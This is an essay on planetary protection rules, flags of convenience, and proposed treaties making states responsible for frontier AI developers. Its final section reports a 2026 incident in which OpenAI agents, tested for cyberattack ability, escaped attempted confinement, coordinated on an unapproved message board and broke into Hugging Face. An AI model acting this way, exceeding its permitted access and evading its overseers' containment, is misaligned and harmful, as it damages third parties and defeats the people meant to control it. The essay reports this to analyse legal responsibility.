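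Mars landers now have to meet limits on bacterial spores, the hardy dormant form that some bacteria take. COSPAR derived these limits from the older probability. A lander that is not looking for living organisms may carry up to 500,000 spores, with no more than 300,000 on its surfaces, where the average may not exceed 300 per square metre. If the lander is looking for living organisms, or will enter a region where Earth microbes might grow, the surface limit falls to 30 spores, either for the whole lander or for the relevant parts.

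Technicians count spores by heating a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes and seeing what grows on a laboratory plate over three days. Most microbes in nature will not grow in a laboratory, according to the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012). The count therefore indicates how clean the spacecraft is but does not include every living microbe on it.

These limits suit small landers. A spacecraft with 300 spores per square metre meets both surface limits only if its surface is no larger than 1,000 square metres, so larger spacecraft have to be cleaner. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) told COSPAR's panel in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* that the current requirements do not work for robotic missions with more than 1,500 square metres of surface, or for crewed missions. Astronauts carry microbes that multiply during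 the mission, so a NASA white paper calls people on Mars "a continuous contamination source".

In September 2026 Isaacman ordered NASA to return to the 1 in 10,000 limit as a baseline while it reviews its rules. Missions searching for life keep their existing requirements. On 29 September COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar option for Mars, which could let a mission use a model of how contamination might spread instead of meeting the spore limits. Cowing (2026) reported in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* that the change still needed the Bureau's approval. NASA (2026) had already advertised for outside experts to spend the autumn recalculating the chances that microbes escape from a spacecraft, survive and grow on Mars.

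A probability limit makes sense for missions that cannot meet a spore limit, but it is harder to enforce. A second laboratory can repeat a spore count, while reviewers checking a modelled probability have to question the assumptions that the mission's own engineers chose.

### One in a million for material from Mars

The European standard for samples from Mars is much stricter. It covers unsterilized Martian particles at least 0.01 micrometres across, about a tenth the size of the smallest known microbes. The probability that even one of them escapes into Earth's environment must be no more than one in a million over the first 100 years after launch from Mars. COSPAR's guidelines require containment but do not give a figure.

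The one-in-a-million figure dates from the late 1990s, when it applied to particles of 0.2 micrometres or more, then thought to be about the minimum size of a living cell. Biologists later found smaller microbes, so the European Science Foundation's group revisited the size limit in 2012. Stoll reports that a 2025 review kept the current standard but described the figure as "a practical convention". The reviewers recommended studying whether recent pandemics had changed what risks the public will accept.

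Nobody can test a return capsule a million times, so engineers have to combine the failure rates of its separate barriers. Suppose a capsule has three: a sealed container, a second container around it, and an outer shell that protects both on landing. Each fails in one flight out of 100, and material escapes only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a release is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

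Now suppose that one flight in 10,000 ends in a crash violent enough to break all three barriers at once. The chance of a release becomes:

0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101, or about one in 9,900.

That is roughly 100 times the limit. A fourth barrier would hardly help, because the same crash would break it. Testing the barriers separately would not reveal the problem either, since the risk of a crash raises each one's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.01%.

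Multiplying the three rates is correct only if one failure does not make another more likely. A crash, a shared design error or a rushed inspection team can each make several failures more likely at once. COSPAR addresses crashes, the most obvious common cause, by prohibiting any destructive impact on return. If a mission's containment seems to have failed on the way back and the crew or controllers cannot sterilize the sample, the spacecraft should not return to the Earth or the Moon.

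### The Apollo quarantine

The Outer Space Treaty was already in force when Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969. NASA had to contain any unknown organism the mission might have brought back. Few scientists expected life on the Moon, but nobody could rule it out.

NASA planned to isolate the astronauts, their equipment and the lunar samples. The crew put on isolation suits after splashdown, moved into a sealed trailer on the recovery ship and travelled in it to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. They spent 21 days in quarantine. Laboratory staff kept the lunar rocks in sealed cabinets and exposed animals and plants to lunar material to see whether it harmed them.

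Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, later used archival records to show that the quarantine precautions were more inadequate than was widely known, Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck*. Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". According to IFLScience, the capsule vented its air during descent, and the hatch was open in the Pacific before the crew reached the trailer. Containment also failed inside the laboratory.

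Officials accepted these weaknesses because they thought life on the Moon was very unlikely, while the dangers to the crew were immediate. Keeping the astronauts sealed in a hot capsule until a crane lifted it onto the ship would have reduced the risk to everyone else, but it might have hurt the crew. NASA was also trying to meet President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon and returning safely before the end of the 1960s.

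Opening the hatch made little sense as a containment measure, because the trailer and the laboratory could not hold back anything that had already reached the ocean. Three barriers used one after another offer much less protection than three that enclose the same sample at once. The decision is easy to defend, however, as one made for the safety of three men in a rough sea.

NASA dropped the quarantine for later landings once it was clear the Moon was lifeless. Other countries had shared the risk without any say in the decision. Article IX would not have given them a say, because its duty to consult covers only interference with space activities.

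### American and Chinese plans for Martian samples

NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples on Mars since it landed in 2021, but the United States has no mission to bring them back. NASA and ESA had planned a joint one, but its estimated cost reached $11 billion and the return date slipped to 2040. NASA ended that effort in 2025 (Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). A new team will start looking for cheaper approaches in January 2027. Its final report is due the following winter (David, 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*).

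China will probably be the first country to bring samples back from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and return the samples around 2031, and the spacecraft has reached the prototype stage. Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) describes a laboratory in Hefei that will sterilize, open and test the samples. An official there confirmed that China will follow COSPAR's policy. Japan's MMX mission is already on its way, but it will collect material from Mars's largest moon rather than Mars itself.

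Tianwen-3 may need more careful containment than the NASA–ESA mission would have. The 2025 European review concluded that Perseverance's samples were very unlikely to contain living organisms, because the rover cannot drill deep enough to reach material shielded from cosmic radiation. Tianwen-3 will drill beneath the surface, and its first scientific aim is to look for traces of life, according to Deng (2026), in *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces*, so the reviewers' estimate does not automatically apply to its samples. Even for Perseverance's samples, the reviewers saw no grounds for relaxing the containment standard.

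Testing the samples will also be difficult. *Mars sample return campaign* (2026) presents the results of a team that NASA and ESA assembled to define a biological hazard and develop a test for one. COSPAR warns that a universal test may not be credible, because a laboratory cannot know what an unknown organism would do. The European review therefore recommends keeping samples in high containment until scientists can prove them harmless.

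### The tardigrades on Beresheet

SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, built the Beresheet lunar lander with Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned company. SpaceX launched the lander from Florida in February 2019, and it crashed on the Moon that April. The lander carried an archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit. In August the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive had also contained a few thousand dried tardigrades, and that the foundation had not told SpaceIL about them.

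The FAA had reviewed the payload before launch, but it relied on others to disclose the contents. The foundation had to tell SpaceIL what was in the archive, and SpaceIL had to pass this on through the launch company before the FAA could consult NASA's experts about it. The foundation did not tell SpaceIL. Officials therefore had the power to object and access to people who understood the risk, but did not know there was anything to ask about. Continuing supervision could not have corrected the mistake after launch.

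If the foundation had disclosed the tardigrades, officials might well have let them fly. COSPAR's rules for the Moon did not limit the number of organisms on a lander, and dried tardigrades cannot revive or reproduce without water. The episode probably did not cause harmful contamination in COSPAR's sense, but a supplier could hide something in the same way on a private mission to Mars.

Later changes have only partly addressed this. The FAA rewrote its launch rules in 2020 and now asks applicants to disclose a payload's composition and any smaller payloads on board, but applicants can disclose only what their suppliers have told them.

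COSPAR divided lunar landings into two groups in 2021. Missions to the poles or to permanently shadowed craters must list organic materials in amounts above one kilogram, and their operators should consider every subsidiary payload. Other landers must list only volatile materials, propellant residues and combustion products. Beresheet was bound for a plain far from the poles, so under these rules its operator would not have to list the tardigrades. Even a polar lander could omit them, because a few thousand tardigrades weigh far less than a kilogram.

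A more direct remedy would be to require everyone who supplies part of a payload to sign a declaration, with penalties for false statements. Officials could then pursue a supplier that concealed something, as well as the licence holder it deceived.

### Are the rules too strict or too weak?

The potential harm from biological contamination depends partly on its direction. If Earth microbes spread on Mars, scientists might lose their only chance to study any native life there. That loss would be serious and irreversible, but limited. If a Martian organism spread on Earth, nobody can predict how extensive the damage would be.

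The case for looser rules is stronger for contamination carried from Earth than for contamination brought back. COSPAR accepts that the chance of Earth microbes multiplying on other worlds is extremely low, because most surfaces there are hostile to life. Isaacman argues that procedure-heavy rules from another era slow exploration. Astronauts will bring far more microbes than robots do, so strict limits on robots may protect Mars only until people arrive.

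Cost is a weaker argument. The Israeli science journalist Blizovsky (2026), in *לקראת משימות מאוישות*, reports an ESA estimate that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5% of the cost of the Rosalind Franklin rover mission, compared with less than 1% for ESA's Trace Gas Orbiter. The prospect of human landings is also a reason to keep robots clean until then, since robotic missions may offer the last chance to study an uncontaminated Mars. COSPAR opposes relaxing the goals of planetary protection for crewed missions, although it accepts that crews cannot work in entirely closed systems.

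Martian meteorites already reach Earth naturally, and critics of strict sample-return rules can cite them as evidence that returned samples are safe. COSPAR counts such natural deliveries as a reason to exempt samples taken from some small bodies, but not samples from Mars. Meteorites are imperfect evidence of safety because many spend millions of years exposed to radiation in space, whereas engineers design a return capsule to keep its contents intact for a journey of months.

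The case for stronger rules starts from the size of the possible harm. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, which few governments would accept for a scientific mission. But the European limit of one in a million applies to the release of a particle, and most particles would presumably be lifeless dust. If a released particle had a one in a million chance of causing such a catastrophe, expected deaths would fall to 0.008. Engineers can calculate the chance of a leak, but nobody knows, even roughly, the chance that a released particle would cause a catastrophe, so nobody can tell whether the limit is strict enough.

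When the danger is so uncertain, it matters a great deal who judges whether the containment is adequate. At present, the agency that wants the samples also decides whether they are safe to bring to Earth. ESA convenes a special safety panel for missions that return Martian material, but it appoints the panel's members itself. COSPAR reviews a mission only if the state asks it to. The Apollo programme shows how a government may choose when it has to weigh an unlikely danger to everyone against a deadline and the safety of its own crew.

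Some scientists want to keep unknown organisms physically separate from Earth's biosphere until researchers understand them, EarthSky reports. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a proposal for a containment laboratory on the Moon, where a crash would not release anything on Earth. But staff would eventually have to come home, and NASA did a poor job of quarantining people in 1969. The laboratory would also complicate COSPAR's current approach, which treats the Earth and the Moon as one environment so that people can travel freely between them.

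Independent review would be cheaper than a lunar laboratory and could start sooner. Foreign experts could check a mission's calculations, look for single faults that could defeat several safeguards at once, and publish their objections before the spacecraft leaves Mars, while its operators can still abandon the samples. Neither the treaty nor COSPAR's policy requires such a review, so China alone can decide whether Tianwen-3's containment is safe enough to bring the samples to Earth.

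## Competition between states for lightly regulated companies

Article VI leaves governments to decide how strictly they license space companies, so a government could offer easy terms to attract foreign business. For decades, shipowners have been able to seek out easier terms by choosing the country where they register their ships.

### How a flag of convenience works

On the high seas, a ship is governed mainly by the state where its owner registers it, known as the flag state. That state sets the rules on safety, crew training and working conditions, and other states have little power over the ship until it enters their waters. After the Second World War, more and more owners registered their ships in Panama, Liberia and Honduras, which accepted foreign owners and offered lower taxes and lighter rules, as Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) recounts in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags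 of Deceit’*. Critics called these registers flags of convenience.

Suppose a Greek company registers an old tanker in a country that rarely inspects ships. The company saves on maintenance and the country collects a fee. If the tanker breaks up off Spain and oil washes onto Spanish beaches, the claims for compensation are mainly against the shipowner and its insurers. The country that registered the ship bears almost none of the cost of its poor inspections.

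At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had about 45% of the world's cargo capacity on their registers, according to figures in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan.

Governments tried to stop this by treaty. Since 1958 the law of the sea has required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but no treaty defines the term. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, Guinea argued that it could ignore a ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because the link was missing. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, not to let other states challenge a registration.

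Not all open registers have become lax, however. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest have at most one poor mark out of 19 in an industry assessment. The assessment comes from a shipowners' association, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho also considers Liberia and the Marshall Islands responsible flag states. Both rely on private inspectors and can strike a bad ship off the register.

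Owners of the worst ships then look for another register, and they can escape supervision as long as one state will accept them without it. Gabon, for example, let a company based in the United Arab Emirates run its register, which by 2024 was the fastest-growing in the world because it accepted tankers that evade oil sanctions.

### Why space is less inviting

A state that licenses space companies carelessly takes on more risk than a careless flag state. Article VI makes it responsible for their national activities, and if it is also a launching State, its liability for damage is unlimited. Von der Dunk (2012), in *Towards ‘Flags of Convenience’ in Space?*, suggests that this liability may deter states from becoming flags of convenience. He also argues that national rules on what operators must repay were already fairly similar, and that a failed rocket is most likely to hit the country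 that launched it, which gives that country a selfish reason to check the rocket.

Moving abroad may not free a company from its home government's rules. Most states with space laws license at least some of their nationals' activities in other countries, though they disagree about which state is the appropriate one to supervise a mission. Sea Launch, for example, launched rockets from a floating platform in the Pacific. The platform and its control ship were originally registered in Liberia, a flag of convenience, but the launches still needed an American licence.

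Export controls are another obstacle to relocating. American law treats rockets and many spacecraft as sensitive technology, so a company needs the government's permission to send designs abroad or even to show them to foreign engineers. A company that wants to leave the United States therefore needs that permission to take its designs with it.

Uncapped liability deters states less than it seems to, especially small ones. Suppose a country earns $2 million a year from licensing a foreign company's launches, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that causes $5 billion in damage. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, so the business looks profitable. If the country could never pay more than $500 million, its own expected cost falls to $50,000 a year, and victims bear the rest.

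A state can also host satellite operators without becoming a launching State, or at least while denying that it is one, as the Netherlands did over NSS-6 and NSS-7. It would still be responsible under Article VI, but a victim's government would have to prove a breach.

*Public Space Private Patents*, a law journal note, argues that the problem is worse in space because a spacecraft never enters a destination port, where officials could inspect it. Although this is true after launch, every satellite first passes through a launch site, and few countries have one. If those countries refused payloads that lacked a credible licence, they could do much of what port inspectors do for shipping. India did not refuse Swarm's unlicensed satellites in 2018.

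Von der Dunk proposes copying the law of the sea's genuine link rule into space law before any state has an interest in opposing it. The timing is sensible, but after the *Saiga* judgment the same wording would probably not let other governments reject a registration. A rule requiring launch sites to check for a licence would be easier to enforce.

### What states offer

Governments already compete for space companies by limiting what an operator must repay the state after an accident. Von der Dunk found that in 2012 the maximum was about €60 million per launch for the French company Arianespace and A$750 million in Australia. Britain later set its cap at the French figure, and Australia cut its insurance requirement to no more than A$100 million. Such limits shift risk from companies to the host state's taxpayers, not to victims abroad.

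More recently, states have also begun to compete through laws on space resources. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory on the Moon or an asteroid, but does not expressly mention ownership of material that a company extracts. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own such material. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Luxembourg openly intended its law to attract foreign firms. A company must have an office and its central administration in Luxembourg, but its owners do not have to be Luxembourgish.

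These laws offer legal certainty more than leniency. Luxembourg requires authorization for each mission and makes the operator fully responsible for damage. It also invested about €12 million in the American company Planetary Resources, which opened a subsidiary there, and lost the money when the company ran out of funds. The Japanese company ispace built a small lunar rover in Luxembourg with public support, while its parent company stayed in Japan and under Japanese law. Luxembourg would not have needed to offer subsidies if light regulation had been the main attraction.

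In the United Arab Emirates, too, it is hard to tell whether the law or the money attracts companies. The American company Loft Orbital set up a satellite-building venture in Abu Dhabi with a local investor, an arrangement that would be attractive under almost any licensing law.

Rocket Lab, New Zealand's best-known space company, went in the opposite direction, moving its headquarters from New Zealand to the United States, where it could find investors and government customers. It still launches from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula, which has little air and sea traffic and gives access to many orbits. Those launches need an American licence as well as New Zealand's approval, so the company has more regulators than it would if it had stayed in New Zealand.

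The closest case to a company moving for easier approval is Varda, an American company that makes drug ingredients in orbit. In 2023, its first capsule stayed in space months longer than planned because it lacked permission to land in Utah. Varda landed its second capsule in 2025 in South Australia, which offered a large, empty landing range that was available more often. The move shows that delays can drive activity abroad, but Varda still needed an American re-entry licence and remained subject to American safety rules.

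None of these companies clearly moved to get weaker safety standards. That may be because space law discourages it, or because few countries have imposed rules strict enough to give companies a reason to leave.

### American rules on launches

A leading state can also compete by loosening its own rules. American companies made 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025, according to Transportation Department figures in Novelly (2026), *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*. The department now justifies a series of cuts to launch regulation as necessary to keep that lead. The cuts are separate from the voluntary Space Commerce Certification, which covers missions in orbit.

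The largest change would affect environmental law. On 30 July 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed to waive the requirements of 13 federal laws for launch and re-entry licences. The laws include the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions. Congress allows such a waiver if a requirement is not needed to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy interests.

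The government's main reason is delay. The FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) describes applicants preparing expensive studies for several agencies whose reviews overlap. The FAA licensed a record 204 operations in the 2025 fiscal year and forecasts up to 507 in 2036.

The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry association, supports the waiver and warns that China is trying to overtake the United States. It points out that all 22 NEPA reviews of commercial space activity up to 2023 found either no significant effects or effects that mitigation would make insignificant. This record, in which 19 of the 22 reviews built on previous studies, is good evidence that some reviews repeat earlier work. It is weaker evidence that reviews are useless, because they may have led officials to require the mitigation.

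The California Attorney General's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) make this point with an example from 2025, when the Air Force approved more Falcon launches from Vandenberg and attached 17 pages of measures to protect air, water and wildlife. The comments add that none of the 13 laws has ever stopped a Californian spaceport, and argue that Congress authorized waivers of particular requirements, not of whole laws for every future rocket and launch site.

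The FAA replies that other agencies will still carry out reviews at federal sites. But at a new private site, the FAA licence may be the only occasion for a federal review. Scherer (2026) makes the same objection in *Comments to Federal Aviation Administration Regarding Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions*, although he works for a think tank that promotes innovation and he wants less environmental procedure. He would exempt routine launches from NEPA studies and leave the other 12 laws alone, which would remove most of the duplication without removing the only check on a new site.

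The proposed changes to safety rules are more modest. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) sets out the three that the FAA published on 9 November:

- *Uncontrolled re-entry.* An operator could show that a vehicle will break into pieces too small or scattered to injure several people at once, instead of calculating expected casualties for each type of failure.
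- *Flight abort.* An operator could switch off the system for ending a dangerous flight during one phase and switch it on again later, if an abort would not materially reduce the risk in that phase.
- *Casualty estimates.* Operators would calculate one average for flights that go off course, because the current wording has led some to calculate two.

The FAA says the first option would be as safe as the current rule because a limit on total risk to the public would still apply. It would save each applicant about $5,777, and the third option would save $1,347. These savings are too small to make a rocket company move to another country. Two further proposals would reduce ground safety requirements at some sites and leave launch company staff out of an assessment of debris risk. Jan Hasselman, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told Novelly that the changes are part of "a broader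 pattern of deregulation".

How urgent the changes are depends partly on which forecast is right. The FAA expects about 500 operations a year by 2036, while the Transportation Secretary is preparing for 10,000 a year by 2035. Neither the FAA's announcement of the waiver nor the federation's letter names a company that has left the country because of these rules.

The environmental waiver differs from a flag of convenience in that noise, polluted water and damaged habitats around a launch site mostly harm Americans, who can vote and sue. Lax rules on orbital debris would be closer to a flag of convenience because debris threatens every country's satellites. In January 2026 the FAA withdrew a proposal that would have required companies to remove spent rocket stages from orbit within 25 years, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule*. The agency said it would review the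 costs and its legal authority, and might propose a new rule later.

### What an AI company could move

An AI company can change its country of incorporation in weeks. This would matter much more under a treaty that assigned responsibility by a company's nationality than under rules based on where its products are offered. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to companies that offer models on the European market, wherever they have their headquarters.

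Staff are harder to move. The leading companies depend on a fairly small number of specialists, many of them around San Francisco, London and a few Chinese cities. If a company relocated, some would refuse to go, and rivals would hire them.

Training a frontier model requires a data centre with a huge number of advanced chips and enough electricity for a city. Building one takes a year or more, but a company can rent one abroad and train its next model there without moving its headquarters. Moving hosting is even easier, because a finished model is a set of files that a company can copy to any country with suitable chips. A country's safety rule would therefore be fairly easy to avoid if it covered only models trained or hosted in that country.

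Governments that control chips, money or customers can make regulation harder to avoid. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the United States requires licences to export them to many countries. In 2023 it extended the requirement to buyers with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. A small country that offered AI companies freedom from regulation would still need power stations, investors and American permission to import the chips.

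In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, where energy and state investment are plentiful. The project still depended on American export licences, and OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco. As with Luxembourg's space companies, money explains the choice of location at least as well as light regulation does.

There is better evidence that companies move to avoid export controls. In 2025, press reports described Chinese companies training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use American chips they could not legally import into China. The developers of Manus, an AI agent, moved their company from China to Singapore the same year, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Although the company had left, China's commerce ministry then announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese export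 and investment rules.

No leading American or European AI developer is known to have moved its headquarters abroad to escape safety rules. Companies worried by European rules have usually kept their products out of Europe for a time, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. But this record is weak evidence about what would happen under a strict treaty, because few governments have yet imposed safety rules strict enough to make moving worthwhile.

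Governments may weaken their rules before any company leaves. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, partly to make European companies more competitive. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025 and replaced it with one meant to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. As with rocket launches, the leading companies were already based in the country that loosened its rules.

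A treaty could discourage this competition among its members by setting a minimum standard for regulation. It would not bind countries that stayed out, and one such country with enough chips could attract AI companies seeking light regulation, much as Gabon's ship register attracts shipowners. Some proposals for AI would therefore add trade penalties against countries whose regulation falls below an international standard.

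## Proposals to make states responsible for frontier AI developers

People have suggested the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI since at least 2020, though seldom because of Article VI. Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, argued in *Lessons from history* (2020) that the treaty proves rival powers can agree on rules for a new technology in dangerous times.

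Harding treats the treaty's timing, its modest scope and the politics behind it as a model for AI governance. Governments agreed on the treaty before anyone had walked on the Moon. They settled only what they could agree on, which Harding calls "a feature and not a flaw". They also had leaders who cared about the subject, above all President Kennedy. Harding does not suggest making governments responsible for AI companies, and lists the treatment of companies among the treaty's weaknesses because the abilities of firms such as SpaceX are "not accounted for".

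Harding is right that the drafters did not foresee cheap private launches, but the essay omits Article VI, in which they provided for private operators. That article is the part of the treaty most relevant to an industry run by companies.

An article in Quartz added that the treaty's bans are firm, whereas international statements on AI ethics are vague. In the article, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation objected that fixed rules would soon be wrong or out of date, so a treaty on AI would need a body that could change them. Khan also objected that businesses everywhere already used algorithms, while hardly anyone had a rocket in the 1960s.

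Very few proposals explicitly copy Article VI for frontier AI, and no detailed one seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is the McGill University commentary, which applies Article VI itself to developers of software for spacecraft. Li instead adapts space law to AI.

### Five plans with a similar structure

Most writers who want an international regime for AI take nuclear energy as their starting example. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a common idea is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. One objection is that private companies play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear energy. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty addressed private activity in space by making states responsible for it, and several of the AI proposals include a similar rule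 without citing the treaty.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would apply international standards to the developers in their territory. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might stop selling those countries advanced chips.

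*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits and could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that governments could build one after another: national regulation, an international agency to monitor it, an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries with certified regulation, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models. National regulators might eventually approve each large training run in advance, which Belfield compares to the approval of rocket launches.

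The strictest plan is MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is an American non-profit that believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Its draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require an international agency's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 20 times the draft's upper limit to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

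Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA but with a narrower task. It would enforce a few "red lines", chiefly bans on AI weapons outside meaningful human control and on AI that nobody could contain. States would also have to ensure that every AI system had an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer.

| Plan | Who gives permission? | What does oversight cover? | Does the company's conduct count as the state's? | What follows a breach? |
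|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators | Civilian frontier AI | It need not; the organization judges the state's regulation | The state loses certification and access to markets |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes, after audits | Models above a threshold, and their developers' security and governance | It need not; the institutes deal with the developer | The institutes can pause development |
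| Belfield | National regulators | Large training runs, data centres and releases | It need not; chip sales depend on the state's regulation | Regulators halt the run; a state without certified regulation cannot import advanced chips |
| MIRI | An international agency | Training, chips and research | No, but the state must prevent violations | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action |
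| Chesterman | Each state decides | Weapons, uncontrollable AI and traceability | Not directly | The state answers for its own lack of care; the UN Security Council may act in an emergency |

All five plans could work without attributing developers' conduct to the state, because they give the state its own duties and penalize it for neglecting them. This approach is closer to Capurso's due diligence reading of Article VI than to Cheng's attribution reading.

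MIRI's draft comes closest to Cheng's result. It requires a government to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders. If "prevent" means that the government has to succeed, a secret training run by a private company puts it in breach even if its inspectors did everything possible. But the article on training says only that a government may not "permit" runs above the limit, and a government can hardly permit a run it does not know about. Lawyers would probably argue over these words as they have argued over "assuring" in Article VI.

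The plans also differ on which models a treaty should cover. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a ten-thousandfold difference. The Outer Space Treaty left "national activities" undefined, which caused few problems for decades because there were so few private missions. An AI treaty could not leave its scope undefined, because companies are already training models above and below any likely threshold.

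If governments directed the training in Belfield's joint project, the ordinary rules of attribution would probably attribute the project's conduct to them, even without a special clause.

### What existing law requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it, and China took no part in the negotiations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the convention as the only binding international treaty on AI and finds that it contains no duty aimed at the most capable general-purpose models.

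The convention gives governments much more freedom in how they regulate companies than Article VI does. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must address the risks but may choose how. It declares either that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or that it will take "other appropriate measures", and neither option requires licensing.

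The convention also has exceptions for national security and for research on systems not yet made available for use. The research exception does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue about whether an internal test of a new model qualifies, but even if the test is not exempt, the convention gives other governments no claim for damage.

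General international law may add a duty of due diligence. Chesterman concludes that, even without a treaty, a state must try to prevent its AI systems from causing serious harm abroad, and must notify the countries at risk if harm occurs. But it is uncertain whether this duty covers harm through computer networks. EJIL: Talk!'s *A general obligation of due diligence in international law* (2024) questions whether one general duty covers every kind of activity. Germany and Japan accept such a duty for cyberspace, but the United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice to support one.

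Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further than Chesterman and argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent grave harm. If they are right, a treaty that required licensing would mostly spell out an existing duty. However, they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. A duty to prevent extinction also would not help a country if an AI system only damaged its computers.

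### Three possible clauses

A treaty on frontier AI could make governments answer for companies in at least three ways. In plain words, the clauses might read:

- *Full attribution.* A state is responsible for its companies' frontier AI activities as if it had carried them out itself. Frontier AI must not break into or disrupt computers in another member state.
- *Authorization with due diligence.* Nobody may train, test or release frontier AI without the government's permission. The government must supervise the work for as long as it lasts and take all reasonable measures to prevent harm to other member states. After a serious incident, it must tell them promptly and give them the evidence they need to judge whether it took enough care.
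- *State liability for damage.* If a frontier AI system damages people, property or data in another member state, the operator's home state must pay. The payment includes the cost of investigation and repair, and is due whether or not anyone was at fault.

The ban on break-ins is included because attributing a company's conduct to a state achieves little unless that conduct violates a rule. All three clauses should apply both to the state where a company has its headquarters and to the state from which it runs the system, so that the company cannot avoid them by moving only its headquarters or only its operations.

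### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had turned off some safety filters for the test and tried to confine the models, according to a commentary by Arnold and Llerena first published by Lawfare. An investigation by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unapproved message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

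Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried it out. Both companies are American, so the attack did not cause a dispute between governments. Suppose instead that the servers had been in Canada and the agents had damaged them so badly that Hugging Face had to rebuild them.

Under present law, a Canadian claim against the United States would probably fail. OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes, so the ordinary rules would not attribute the attack to the American government. Canada could argue that the United States had breached a duty of due diligence, but the United States denies that any such general duty exists.

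Even if a tribunal accepted the duty, Canada would have to show that American officials knew or should have known of the danger. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that nobody had identified the attacker when Hugging Face went to law enforcement. Canada's best argument would be that a government with so many frontier developers should have known that such a test could go wrong.

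Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI. A prosecution would be harder, at least under laws like Britain's, where the offence requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorized. HSF Kramer considers it unclear how such offences apply when the attacker is an AI agent.

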